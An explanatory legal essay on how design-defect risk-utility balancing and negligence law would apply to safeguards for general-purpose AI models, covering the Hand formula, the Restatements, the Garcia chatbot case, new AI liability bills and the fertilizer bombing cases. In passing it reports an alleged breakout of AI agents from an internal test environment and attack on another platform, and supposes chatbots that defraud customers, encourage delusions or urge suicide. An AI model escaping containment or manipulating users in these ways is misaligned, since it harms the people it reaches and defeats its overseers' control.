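# Risk-utility balancing and reasonable alternative safeguards for general-purpose AI models

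## What the design-defect test asks

Product liability law lets people recover money from the maker or seller of a product that injured them. In the hardest cases, the product came out exactly as its maker intended and still hurt someone. American judges and juries mostly decide such cases by risk-utility balancing, comparing the harm a different design would have avoided with the added expense and lost usefulness of that design. Lawyers developed the method in cases about barges, lawn mowers and car seats. It also fits the decisions of a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), since the company offers something useful, can foresee that some people will be harmed by it, and could have built or released it differently.

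The AI systems at issue are general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defines a model as a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights, runs the model itself and lets users reach it over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back. Whether a model counts as a "product" is disputed, but risk-utility balancing looks much the same in ordinary negligence law, where it began.

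### The Hand formula

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had to decide who should bear the loss of a barge, the *Anna C*, which broke loose from a Manhattan pier in January 1944, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat. But its attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable when

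B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Hand put no figures into the formula, and his holding was narrow. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. He did not decide whether someone also had to be aboard at night. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

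To illustrate the arithmetic with invented figures, suppose a company sells a lawn mower with no rear guard, so a user who slips on a slope can slide a foot under the blade. Such an injury costs $60,000 on average. A simple guard costs $4 to make, but it makes the mower clumsier in tight corners, which the typical buyer would pay $2 to avoid. A more elaborate guard protects users better but costs more.

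| Design | Chance of a foot injury over the mower's life | Expected loss per mower | Burden per mower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1 in 5,000 | $12 | $0 |
| Simple guard | 1 in 20,000 | $3 | $6 |
| Elaborate guard | 1 in 60,000 | $1 | $10 |

The simple guard cuts the expected loss from $12 to $3, avoiding $9 of harm at a burden of $6, so a company that leaves it off is negligent. The test compares the burden with the $9 of harm avoided because some people will injure themselves whatever the company does. If buyers had put the nuisance at $6 instead of $2, the burden would have been $10 and the company could have left the guard off.

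Real cases seldom supply such exact numbers. *The Schizophrenia of Risk-Benefit Analysis in Design Defect Litigation* (Green, 1995) reports that Hand himself called the formula "illusory" two years later because it is hard in practice to find out how often an injury happens. Jurors also have to value a limb, a life or an ugly design in the same units as the price of a part. Economists do this by looking at how much money people accept for taking risks. Green cites an estimate that American workers receive about $500 a year for an added 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which implies $5 million per death. Green concedes that many people find this kind of valuation jarring.

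### Three kinds of defect and two tests

In product cases the question is whether the product was defective, which can mean three different things. Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, a leading decision of the Supreme Court of California, gave an example of each. The one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the maker's plan. An earthmover built without rear-view mirrors has a design defect, because it follows the plan but the plan is unsafe. A telescope with poor instructions for attaching its sun filter has a warning defect. Jurors can recognise a bad bottle by comparing it with the good ones, but every unit of a design is the same, so they need another standard to judge whether the design is defective.

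The older test for a design defect is based on what consumers expect. It comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American accident law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose formulations courts often adopt. Section 402A, published in 1965, introduced strict liability for products, which makes a seller liable for the harm a defective product causes even if the seller took reasonable care. The section applied to any product sold in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. An official comment explained that this meant more dangerous than an ordinary consumer with the knowledge common in the community would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) recounts that almost every state adopted the section within a few years. Much of its appeal was that injured people no longer had to prove what had gone wrong inside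 a company that held most of the evidence.

That works well for a bottle that explodes or a bicycle whose brakes do not hold, but badly for a machine that does what its designers meant it to do. Buyers often don't know how safe such a machine could be, so they have no expectation to judge it against. Where the danger is obvious, the test can excuse the maker, because a buyer who sees an open hole in a mower's housing expects the danger it creates. Tobriner's court had already rejected that result in a case about such a mower. *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009) argues that the problem arose because the drafters of section 402A were thinking of manufacturing defects and products that defeat their own purpose, and courts then stretched the rule to cover designs in general.

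Twerski and Henderson helped write the replacement as reporters (principal drafters) of the 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under its section 2(b), a design is defective if the seller could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Consumer expectations are still considered, but they can no longer decide a case alone.

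An alternative design must make the product safer overall, not just have spared this particular plaintiff. Twerski and Henderson recount an Illinois case in which a drunk driver hit a Ford Escort from behind at high speed. The Escort driver's seat gave way, and he died. The manufacturers answered that a yielding seat can be safer for drivers in other kinds of collision, and may have protected the passenger in the back. A jury that considered only the driver's death would not have weighed these possible benefits.

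Scholars disagree about how far section 2(b) has displaced the older consumer-expectations test. Clune finds that about half the states have dropped or restricted that test, and thinks they were wrong to do so, because courts that kept it have made it more exacting and jurors prove able to weigh expert evidence under it. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) reports that most courts now use some form of risk-utility balancing but that few have adopted the strict requirement of an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson maintain that the requirement is the rule nearly everywhere. They wrote the requirement and so are hardly neutral, but they examined what evidence plaintiffs had when their cases reached a jury, not just what rules courts announced. Their Connecticut example is hard to dismiss. That state's supreme court rejected the requirement in 1997, yet they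 found no reported Connecticut case in which an ordinary design claim reached a jury without proof of a safer alternative. Anyone preparing for a design case would therefore be wise to prepare evidence of one.

### What goes into the balance

The list of considerations that courts cite most often is the work of John Wade, a torts scholar who published it in 1973, when section 402A was still new. Wade proposed seven:

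1. the product's usefulness to the user and to the public;
2. how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would probably be;
3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need;
4. whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product's usefulness or making it too expensive;
5. whether users could avoid the danger by taking care;
6. how far users would know of the danger, from common knowledge or from warnings;
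7. whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or through insurance.

California jurors get a shorter list. Under jury instruction 1204, reproduced in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, they consider the gravity of the potential harm, its likelihood, the feasibility of a safer design at the time of manufacture, the cost and disadvantages of that design, and any other relevant factor. This list is close to the Hand formula, with gravity as L, likelihood as P, and cost and disadvantages together as B.

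Wade's list is harder to fit to the formula. Green asks what each of these and similar factors would contribute if one took the economics seriously. Warnings and obvious dangers matter only indirectly, because a user who knows of a hazard may avoid it, making an accident less likely. The maker's ability to spread the loss bears on who should pay afterwards, not on whether the guard was worth fitting. New Jersey's courts keep that factor from the jury.

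Green is equally strict about what may count as a benefit. In a 1980s suit over cigarettes, one manufacturer wanted the industry's jobs, taxes and exports counted as benefits. The judge allowed evidence only of the pleasure that smokers got. Green agrees with the judge. Wages are a cost of making cigarettes, since the workers could be producing something else, and taxes only move money from one party to another. Courts with a looser idea of reasonableness do consider broader social effects, and Green complains that judges switch between the two approaches, often without noticing.

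### The comparison is marginal

The proposed change to the mower is a guard, so the relevant figures are the $9 of harm it avoids and the $6 it costs. Wade's first factor, the usefulness of the whole product, can lead people to make the serious mistake of weighing the mower's total value against its expected harm instead. If the mower is worth $400 to its owner over its life, that value far exceeds the $12 expected loss without a guard. Almost any mower would pass this comparison, however carelessly designed.

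Green imagines a vaccine that prevents AIDS completely but gives one person in a million a week-long rash. If the maker could prevent the rash by swapping one inert coating ingredient for another that costs the same and works as well, the vaccine is defectively designed, despite its enormous value to the world. The product's price is irrelevant for the same reason. A safety feature that doubles the price of a cheap product is worth adding if it avoids more harm than it costs.

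*Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, a national survey of appellate decisions, found that judges generally describe the test as weighing the product's risks against its utility. The survey calls this formulation incorrect and says that juries ordinarily decide a much narrower "microbalance" of the one feature the plaintiff says was missing. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury charge, *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999), which states the test correctly, jurors decide whether the safety gained by the proposed change would have been greater than the resulting costs or disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness and any new danger.

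The same reasoning limits what a plaintiff can demand. The elaborate guard passes when compared with a bare mower, because it avoids $11 of harm for $10. But it costs $4 more than the simple guard and avoids only $2 more harm, so a company that has already fitted the simple guard has done enough. More than one design can be reasonably safe, according to the notes to the New Jersey charge, and a maker does not have to pick the best one.

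Weighing a whole category of product, total risks against total benefits, is a different exercise, and American courts have declined to take it on. Twerski and Henderson give the example of alcoholic drinks. Taking out the alcohol would protect people who abuse them and would ruin them for everybody else, and whether such things should be on sale at all is a matter for legislatures. (The Third Restatement leaves a narrow opening for products so dangerous and so nearly useless that a plaintiff need show no alternative.)

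### Who has to prove it

*Barker* shows how parties dispute alternatives in practice. In 1970 Ray Barker, filling in for the regular operator, was using a high-lift loader to raise lumber on a steep slope at a building site. Coworkers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. When he did, a falling piece of lumber struck him. His experts said the loader should have had outriggers (arms that reach out to steady a machine), a roll bar, seat belts, an automatic lock on the levelling lever and a "park" position. The maker's experts replied that outriggers would have turned the loader into a crane, a different machine for different terrain, and that a seat belt would have slowed an operator trying to escape. The jury sided with the maker, ten to two.

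The Supreme Court of California reversed because the trial judge had told the jurors that a defective design must be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". Tobriner gave plaintiffs two routes instead. They can prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Or they can prove that its design caused the injury, and then the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Tobriner shifted the burden because the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters that the maker, rather than the plaintiff, knows about.

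Under section 2(b), the plaintiff bears the burden of identifying an alternative, showing that it was feasible, and showing that its omission made the product not reasonably safe. Clune objects that this restores the obstacles that strict liability was meant to remove. The allocation matters most when there is little evidence. A jury that cannot tell whether a design was worth its risks must find for the plaintiff under instruction 1204 and for the maker under section 2(b). New Jersey divides the burden, requiring the plaintiff to prove that a practical alternative existed and the maker to prove any claim that nobody could have known of the danger.

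### How close this is to negligence

California has a separate instruction for plaintiffs who sue a manufacturer in negligence. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003), jurors balance what the company knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of safety measures. This is nearly the same weighing that instruction 1204 calls for. Twerski and Henderson acknowledge that their own rule, section 2(b), resembles negligence by design. They meant it to express Hand's formula in plain words. But many judges were attached to the language of strict liability, and the two write that they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability", so they kept "negligence" and "fault" out of the main text.

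The design-defect test still differs from negligence in some ways. Jurors in a negligence case judge the company's conduct by what it knew or should have known, while jurors in a design case under *Barker* judge the product and may use hindsight, so a company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. In New Jersey, jurors assume that the maker knew of the danger and then consider whether it was careful, but the maker is not liable if it proves that the danger was unknowable. According to Twerski and Henderson, most American courts do not hold sellers to information that was unavailable at the time of sale. In the courts that do, the jury still weighs risk against utility, but with later information.

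Full strict liability would involve no weighing. The maker would pay for all the harm its product caused, however well it had chosen the design. Under negligence or section 2(b), the company that fits the simple guard owes nothing to the few customers who still injure a foot, because it took every precaution that was worth its cost. Under full strict liability it would pay for those injuries as well, about $3 a mower. It would have reason to fit the guard under any of these rules, but they differ in who bears the remaining harm. No American court has applied full strict liability to product designs. Twerski and Henderson think it unworkable, partly because almost any accident has many products among its causes, and partly because users who were sure of compensation would take less care.

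## Which laws and decision-makers would apply the test to an AI model

Anyone judging a safeguard must first identify the governing rule, because it determines who weighs risk against utility, whether the injured person must propose an alternative, and whether the safeguard's cost counts.

In the United States, negligence applies by default. Ramakrishnan notes that it is the only kind of accident liability that clearly covers AI developers today, because it governs every activity that foreseeably risks injuring others. Product liability also applies if a court accepts that the model, or the app built on it, is a product. A judge decides that question, often before any jury hears the case.

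### Courts disagree about whether software is a product

Courts have generally not applied strict product liability to services, such as a doctor's advice, or to ideas. Sharkey illustrates the exemption for ideas with a federal appeals case about *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. People who used the book to forage became severely ill, but the court dismissed their product claims against the publisher because the book's contents were thought and expression. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart directly, like an instrument. A court could treat a chatbot that identifies mushrooms from photographs like the book or like the charts. Sharkey reports that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom.

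In 2023 two California courts disagreed about whether to treat social media as a product. A federal judge, hearing claims that the platforms had addicted teenagers, considered whether each disputed feature, such as an endless feed or the lack of a limit on screen time, was more like a physical object or an idea, and let product claims go ahead on that basis. A state judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed. According to Sharkey, the state judge reasoned that a product is static, whereas no two users get the same experience from a platform's algorithm. Appeals courts have since added little on AI, though Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri decision that a ride-hailing app is a product.

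The first major ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months in intense conversations with characters on the app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, including product liability and negligence.

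Accounts differ on how far the ruling went. *Judge* (2025), by the legal news service Mealey's, reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its outputs are not protected speech. The order is narrower on both points. As the law firm Winston & Strawn correctly explains in *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the app is a product only "so far as" the claims arise from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output counted as speech, which left the company free to argue the point again later.

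Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. She objected to content, namely what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of these design choices. The judge also relied on a Florida case in which a pedestrian, hit by a Lyft driver, blamed the app for distracting the driver. That complaint also concerned how the software worked rather than any idea it expressed.

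The ruling has limited weight as precedent. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and a federal trial court's reading of Florida law does not bind other courts. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 report that Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, had agreed to settle this case and four others, so an appeal is unlikely to clarify the ruling.

The distinction between content and design in *Garcia* would still affect how people argue about safeguards. For the same poisoning injury, a plaintiff could complain that the model explained how to make the poison, which is a complaint about content, or that the developer left out a filter it could have fitted, which is a complaint about design. The design complaint is stronger under the reasoning in *Garcia*. It is also stronger under risk-utility balancing, because the plaintiff has identified an alternative.

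### Sharkey's case for product liability

Sharkey proposes that courts decide whether software is a product by considering why product liability exists, rather than whether software is tangible. One reason it exists is that a single mistake in a mass-produced item can injure many people. Courts have used this reasoning to exempt a scuba class and a one-of-a-kind swimming pool from product liability. ChatGPT, by contrast, starts from the same code for every user. On this approach, a general-purpose model offered to the public is a product, while a version that a law firm has tuned on its own files to imitate its style looks more like a service.

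Sharkey also thinks the law can handle a product that changes after sale or that other companies build into something else. In one US Supreme Court case, a manufacturer supplied bare turbines and another company later added parts containing asbestos. The court held that the turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn about the asbestos, partly because the maker of the main product is often better placed to warn about the finished machine. By analogy, a company that learns that users are retraining its image generator to make sexual images of children may have a duty to build in safeguards. Sharkey would assign liability to whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, which will often be the developer when the flaw is in the underlying model.

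Sharkey's other main argument is that lawsuits bring out information about a product's risks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medicine before sale, but some risks appear only once a large and varied population takes it. The threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for these risks, and regulators can then use what it finds. Sharkey expects liability to work the same way for AI, filling the gap until regulators write their own rules.

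Ramakrishnan, by contrast, expects liability to discourage testing. A company that tests for a danger and finds it creates evidence for people who later sue, and may also expose itself to punitive damages. Drug makers have the same incentive not to test, but the FDA requires them to. Ramakrishnan points out that AI developers have no comparable regulator, which weakens Sharkey's analogy. This objection applies to relying on lawsuits of any kind, including negligence suits, and both scholars want regulation before release as well as liability afterwards.

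### Harm without a sale

Ramakrishnan's main objection to product liability is that it covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. Several of the ways in which a powerful model could cause harm involve neither:

- An employee steals the weights because the developer secured them badly.
- A foreign adversary intercepts the weights on their way to a government laboratory for testing.
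- The developer gives a private copy to an outside tester without checking whether that organisation is trustworthy.
- The developer uses a model internally, for example as a sales agent on message boards, and the model encourages a stranger's delusions until the stranger attacks someone.
- The developer publishes the weights with no commercial motive.

Negligence law can apply to all five. The last is the least clear, because a company may give a model away to win business elsewhere, and a court could treat that as commercial distribution.

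Courts could interpret "distribute" to include giving a model away for no commercial reason, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Product liability reaches everyone in the supply chain, not just the original maker, so a hobbyist who downloads the model and puts it in a free app would also be a distributor and could owe damages for a flaw the developer left in the model.

California's suit against OpenAI is a recent example of alleged harm without distribution. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of the company's internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that the state sued in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested its models in a flawed way and without proper oversight. That harm would have come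 from testing, before any customer was involved, so a product claim would have been difficult to bring. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

California's complaint calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and accuses it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as public safety. California courts decide what is unreasonable partly by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social usefulness of the conduct. This comparison could be much wider than the one in a design case, because it can cover a whole activity and not only one missing safeguard. Plaintiffs can also combine legal theories. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI pleads negligence, strict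 liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

### When the fault lies in the process

Even where a company has sold access to a model, Ramakrishnan thinks that asking about its design can mislead a jury. The system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the developer, is plausibly part of the design, and one that tells the model to please the user above all else could be a bad design. But an automated process of trial and error finds the model's weights, rather than engineers drawing them up as they would a mower's housing. If the developer tests too little and misses a dangerous tendency, its mistake was in the testing. A juror following California's instruction 1204 would have to consider the cost of an "alternative design" when the issue is how much testing was enough.

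Monitoring raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer sells access to several chatbots and runs an in-house model that monitors them all for misuse. The monitoring model misses signs that a user is preparing a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The victims have a product liability claim if the monitoring model is a component of what the developer sells, but only a negligence claim if it is a separate internal tool. The outcome would depend on how the developer had connected its systems, which has little to do with how careful it was. If human reviewers had missed the same signs, the victims would have no defective design on which to base a claim.

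Sharkey's partial answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is that choices such as how to clean training data and how to test can be evidence in a product case. Ramakrishnan accepts this but fears that jurors told to examine a finished product will misjudge the importance of those choices. Plaintiffs can usually plead negligence alongside a design claim, but that may not solve the problem. A California appeals court has held that if a vehicle's design was not defective, its maker could not have been negligent in designing it. A plaintiff who loses the design claim because the jury was confused could therefore lose the negligence claim as well.

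Negligence law has gaps too. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that it seldom compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm. If a careless developer's sales chatbot defrauds a customer, or its companion chatbot draws a child into sexual conversation and causes severe distress, current negligence law may not compensate the victim. Ramakrishnan would have judges extend the duty of care to such cases and let juries infer carelessness from plainly flawed behaviour, such as a chatbot urging a child towards suicide, without further proof of what the company did wrong.

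Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on coverage. Securing weights, vetting testers and watching for misuse are among a developer's most important safeguards, and product liability covers them poorly or not at all. Ramakrishnan still accepts that treating models as products may be justified overall, as a supplement to negligence. The choice between negligence and product liability matters less for a filter or refusal policy in a publicly sold model, because jurors would weigh nearly the same factors under either rule.

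### A version of strict liability that tolerates imperfect safeguards

A third position is to revive the strict liability of section 402A. The Third Restatement confines strict liability mainly to manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its maker's plan. That definition works for an airbag, which has no manufacturing defect if it inflates under exactly the conditions its designers chose, even if a passenger is hurt. But developers often define an AI safeguard by its goal, such as "filter harmful content". Every harmful answer that gets through then departs from their plan. The developer would have to pay for it however good the filter was, so the rule would penalise companies for adding safeguards.

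The proposed solution is to return to what section 402A arguably meant at first, which is that a product is defective when it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. People clearly warned that a filter sometimes fails do not expect it to be perfect, so one failure would not prove a defect. This is a sensible way to treat injured users, but it does much less for someone whom a stranger injures with the model's help, since that person never read the warning and had no expectations of the product. Ramakrishnan raises the same difficulty about consumer-expectation tests in general.

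### What the statutes and bills say

Legislators have begun to write rules that bypass some of these disputes. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would let injured people and government lawyers sue AI developers in federal court. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states carry out through their own laws and courts.

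California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also govern developers, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks | Does it weigh a safeguard's cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate bill, section 101 | Not enacted | Was the design careless, given a reasonable alternative? Or was the product unreasonably dangerous? | Implicitly, through "reasonable" |
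| Future of Life Institute bill, section 7 | Proposal | Is the model defective under the state's existing tests, considering its controls, security and testing? | Only if the state's existing test does |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Did the product give the safety that people are entitled to expect? | Not expressly |
| California SB 53 | In force | Does the developer have a safety framework, and does it report serious incidents? | No |
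| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Has the developer kept serious risks within limits it set in advance? | No, it uses a risk limit |

The Senate bill combines the two American traditions. A claimant who alleges careless design must prove that a reasonable alternative existed at the time of sale or distribution, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". This rule closely follows section 2(b) of the Third Restatement. A separate provision borrows the language of section 402A and makes the developer strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it "exercised all possible care". The bill states the requirement of an alternative only for the first type of claim. Claimants who could not identify a better safeguard would try the second, and judges would have to decide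 what "unreasonably dangerous" means, which American courts have argued about since 1965.

The bill's definitions partly answer Ramakrishnan's objections. "Design" includes the choice of training data, testing, auditing and unexpected skills that appear in the system. "Harm" includes financial loss and serious emotional distress. But the definition of design does not mention monitoring after release, and the tests for a defective product are based on its condition when it was sold or distributed. A model that its developer used only internally would never be sold or distributed, although the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who builds a system for their own use.

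Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a frontier model is a product even when the developer delivers it as a service. The bill defines a frontier model roughly as one that can do several kinds of mental work and could cause death or other serious harm if nobody controlled it. It also makes the developer responsible for the model's outputs. Covering outputs goes further than *Garcia*, which excluded ideas and expressions, and a state law of this kind could still face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

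Section 7 keeps each state's existing tests for a defect and adds three groups of factors. The first covers whether a person could realistically have understood, directed and stopped the model in time to prevent the harm. The second covers whether the developer took reasonable precautions, including security against weight theft, access limits, monitoring, and refusals and output filters that are "reasonably robust" against attempts to get around them. The third covers whether the developer tested the model thoroughly and independently before release, including whether users could remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

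These factors would help a plaintiff name an alternative safeguard, but they do not include its cost or how many legitimate users it would obstruct. Those considerations would come in only through the state's ordinary law. In a state that uses risk-utility balancing, a judge would have to remind jurors of them, or the jury would have a long list of desirable safeguards and nothing to weigh against it. Under the bill, following the state of the art would also not by itself protect a developer whose model fell short of the listed practices.

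The EU directive expressly treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which leaves one of the gaps Ramakrishnan identified. The directive's test refers to the safety that "a person" is entitled to expect, so it does not depend on what a product's buyer expected. A court may consider how people will foreseeably use the product and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. The directive does not require the injured person to propose an alternative design, but judges may well consider alternatives anyway. In a 2009 airbag case, Germany's highest civil court considered the feasibility and cost of safer designs under similar wording in the previous directive.

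Ramakrishnan summarises SB 53 and the RAISE Act as requiring developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents. The developer largely chooses which safeguards go into its framework, and disputes then arise over whether it kept its promises. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking California's SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI denied it.

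Companies that sign the EU code must also decide in advance how much serious risk is acceptable, then add safeguards until the model is within that limit. This can require less or more than risk-utility balancing would. A developer could stay within its limit while leaving out a cheap filter that would have reduced the risk further, or exceed the limit after taking every precaution that was worth its cost.

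Of the three, SB 53 comes closest to Hand's formula in its opening findings, which state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". That covers the probability and size of the harm but leaves out the burden of preventing it.

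## When a criminal misuses a useful product

The worst harms that people fear from general-purpose models involve a criminal using one to plan a killing, make a weapon or break into a computer network. Most of the victims would never have used the model. Before a jury can compare the cost of a missing safeguard with the harm it would have prevented, these victims must persuade a judge that the developer should be liable for harm caused by another person's crime. Victims of two bombings failed to persuade the courts of this about the products used, although they alleged that a cheap alternative had existed for decades.

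### Duty, foreseeability and causation

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real loss. Risk-utility balancing settles only whether the defendant breached the duty. The judge decides whether there was a duty and, if there wasn't, can dismiss the case at the outset even if everything in the complaint is true. People ordinarily have no duty to stop strangers from committing crimes against each other. The main exceptions are people who have a special relationship with those involved, as a hotel has with its guests, and people whose own actions created the danger.

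Causation has two parts. First, the breach must have made a difference, so a developer can argue that the criminal would have succeeded without the model. The same point affects estimates of how much harm a safeguard would prevent. Second, the breach must be a "proximate" cause, meaning one close enough to the injury for liability to be fair. Defendants often argue that the crime broke the causal chain, which would make it a "superseding" or "supervening" cause.

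Foreseeability matters to both duty and proximate cause. Courts are more likely to find a duty if a reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm, and a crime is less likely to break the chain of causation if the company should have foreseen it. Plaintiffs who sue for a product defect instead of negligence still have to prove causation.

### The fertilizer cases

On 26 February 1993, terrorists bombed the garage under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The building's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued three companies, alleging that the bomb's ingredients included their fertilizers. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), which is one of the closest precedents for a claim that an AI developer left out a safeguard against misuse.

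The Port Authority pointed to an additive process, patented by Samuel Porter in 1968, that stopped one of the two fertilizers from detonating at a nominal extra cost. Deterring bombers was one of its stated purposes, and any manufacturer had been able to use it for free since 1985. Britain and Ireland had required less explosive formulations after bombings there. Several American states had considered doing the same, but manufacturers resisted and the bills failed. The Port Authority also argued that the companies should have told dealers to check that buyers had a lawful purpose.

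Few plaintiffs in design-defect cases can allege such a good alternative. At a hearing, the trial judge said he could not believe a jury would deny recovery on these facts. He dismissed the case anyway and the appeals court affirmed, so no jury compared the cost of the additive with the deaths it might have prevented.

The Third Circuit gave several reasons why the companies owed no duty. As sold, the fertilizers were raw materials that could not explode until the bombers mixed them with other substances, and the maker of a harmless ingredient generally has no duty to stop buyers from turning it into something dangerous. Bombing had nothing to do with the product's purpose. The companies also had no control over the fertilizer after selling it.

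New Jersey courts hold manufacturers responsible for misuse that was "objectively foreseeable". The judges took this to mean what the industry's general experience would lead a reasonable manufacturer to expect, and gave no weight to what a particular company knew. The Port Authority had cited an accidental explosion 50 years earlier, a bombing at the University of Wisconsin almost 30 years earlier, and scattered attacks abroad. On this evidence, the judges considered the World Trade Center bombing no more than "a remote or theoretical possibility".

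New York's rule favoured the companies even more. In an earlier case there, someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop shelf, and a customer died. The plaintiff argued that the maker should have sold solid caplets, which are harder to tamper with. The judge held that manufacturers have no duty to design products to thwart criminal tampering, even though someone had poisoned the same product in the same way four years before.

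The appeals court held that the bombers' deliberate acts broke the chain of causation. It rejected the claim about dealers partly because it could not presume that a warning would have stopped such determined terrorists.

The second case arose from the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995, which killed 168 people. Victims sued ICI Explosives, which they said had made the fertilizer in the bomb. They argued that the company should have sold a less explosive grade, used known additives, or not sold the substance as fertilizer at all. They relied expressly on risk-utility balancing and a reasonable alternative design. The trial judge dismissed the suit in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (Russell, 1996), and the Tenth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998.

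Under Oklahoma law, a later act relieves the original defendant if it meets three conditions, and Russell found that the bombing met them all:

- **It was independent of the defendant's conduct.** The victims called the sale of an easily used explosive an "invitation" to bombers. Russell replied that a substance does not invite people to use it as a weapon merely by being available.
- **It was enough by itself to cause the injury.** The fertilizer may have made the bombing possible, but the bombers directly caused the deaths.
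- **It was not reasonably foreseeable.** Russell accepted that ICI could have foreseen that some terrorist might use its fertilizer. According to the complaint, a speaker had raised the danger at an industry symposium in the early 1970s, where employees of ICI or its group served as chair and moderator. But the typical buyer was a farmer, and one of the bombers had allegedly bought the fertilizer under a false name from a farm cooperative in Kansas.

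The second condition does little to help victims, because a crime can meet it even if the criminal needed the product to act. Most of the argument is therefore about independence and foreseeability.

The product liability claim also failed. According to LexPlug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, a summary of the appeal, the fertilizer was not unreasonably dangerous to its ordinary consumer. A test based on the ordinary consumer protects farmers who use the fertilizer, but not people in an office building that a bomber attacks.

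Both decisions are hard to reconcile with Hand's formula of probability times size. A one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills a million people has the same expected loss as one certain death, and would justify the same spending on precautions. But the reasoning in these cases lets a judge dismiss the attack as too remote without calculating its expected loss. This is a serious problem for victims of a catastrophe, because the largest disasters tend to have the fewest precedents.

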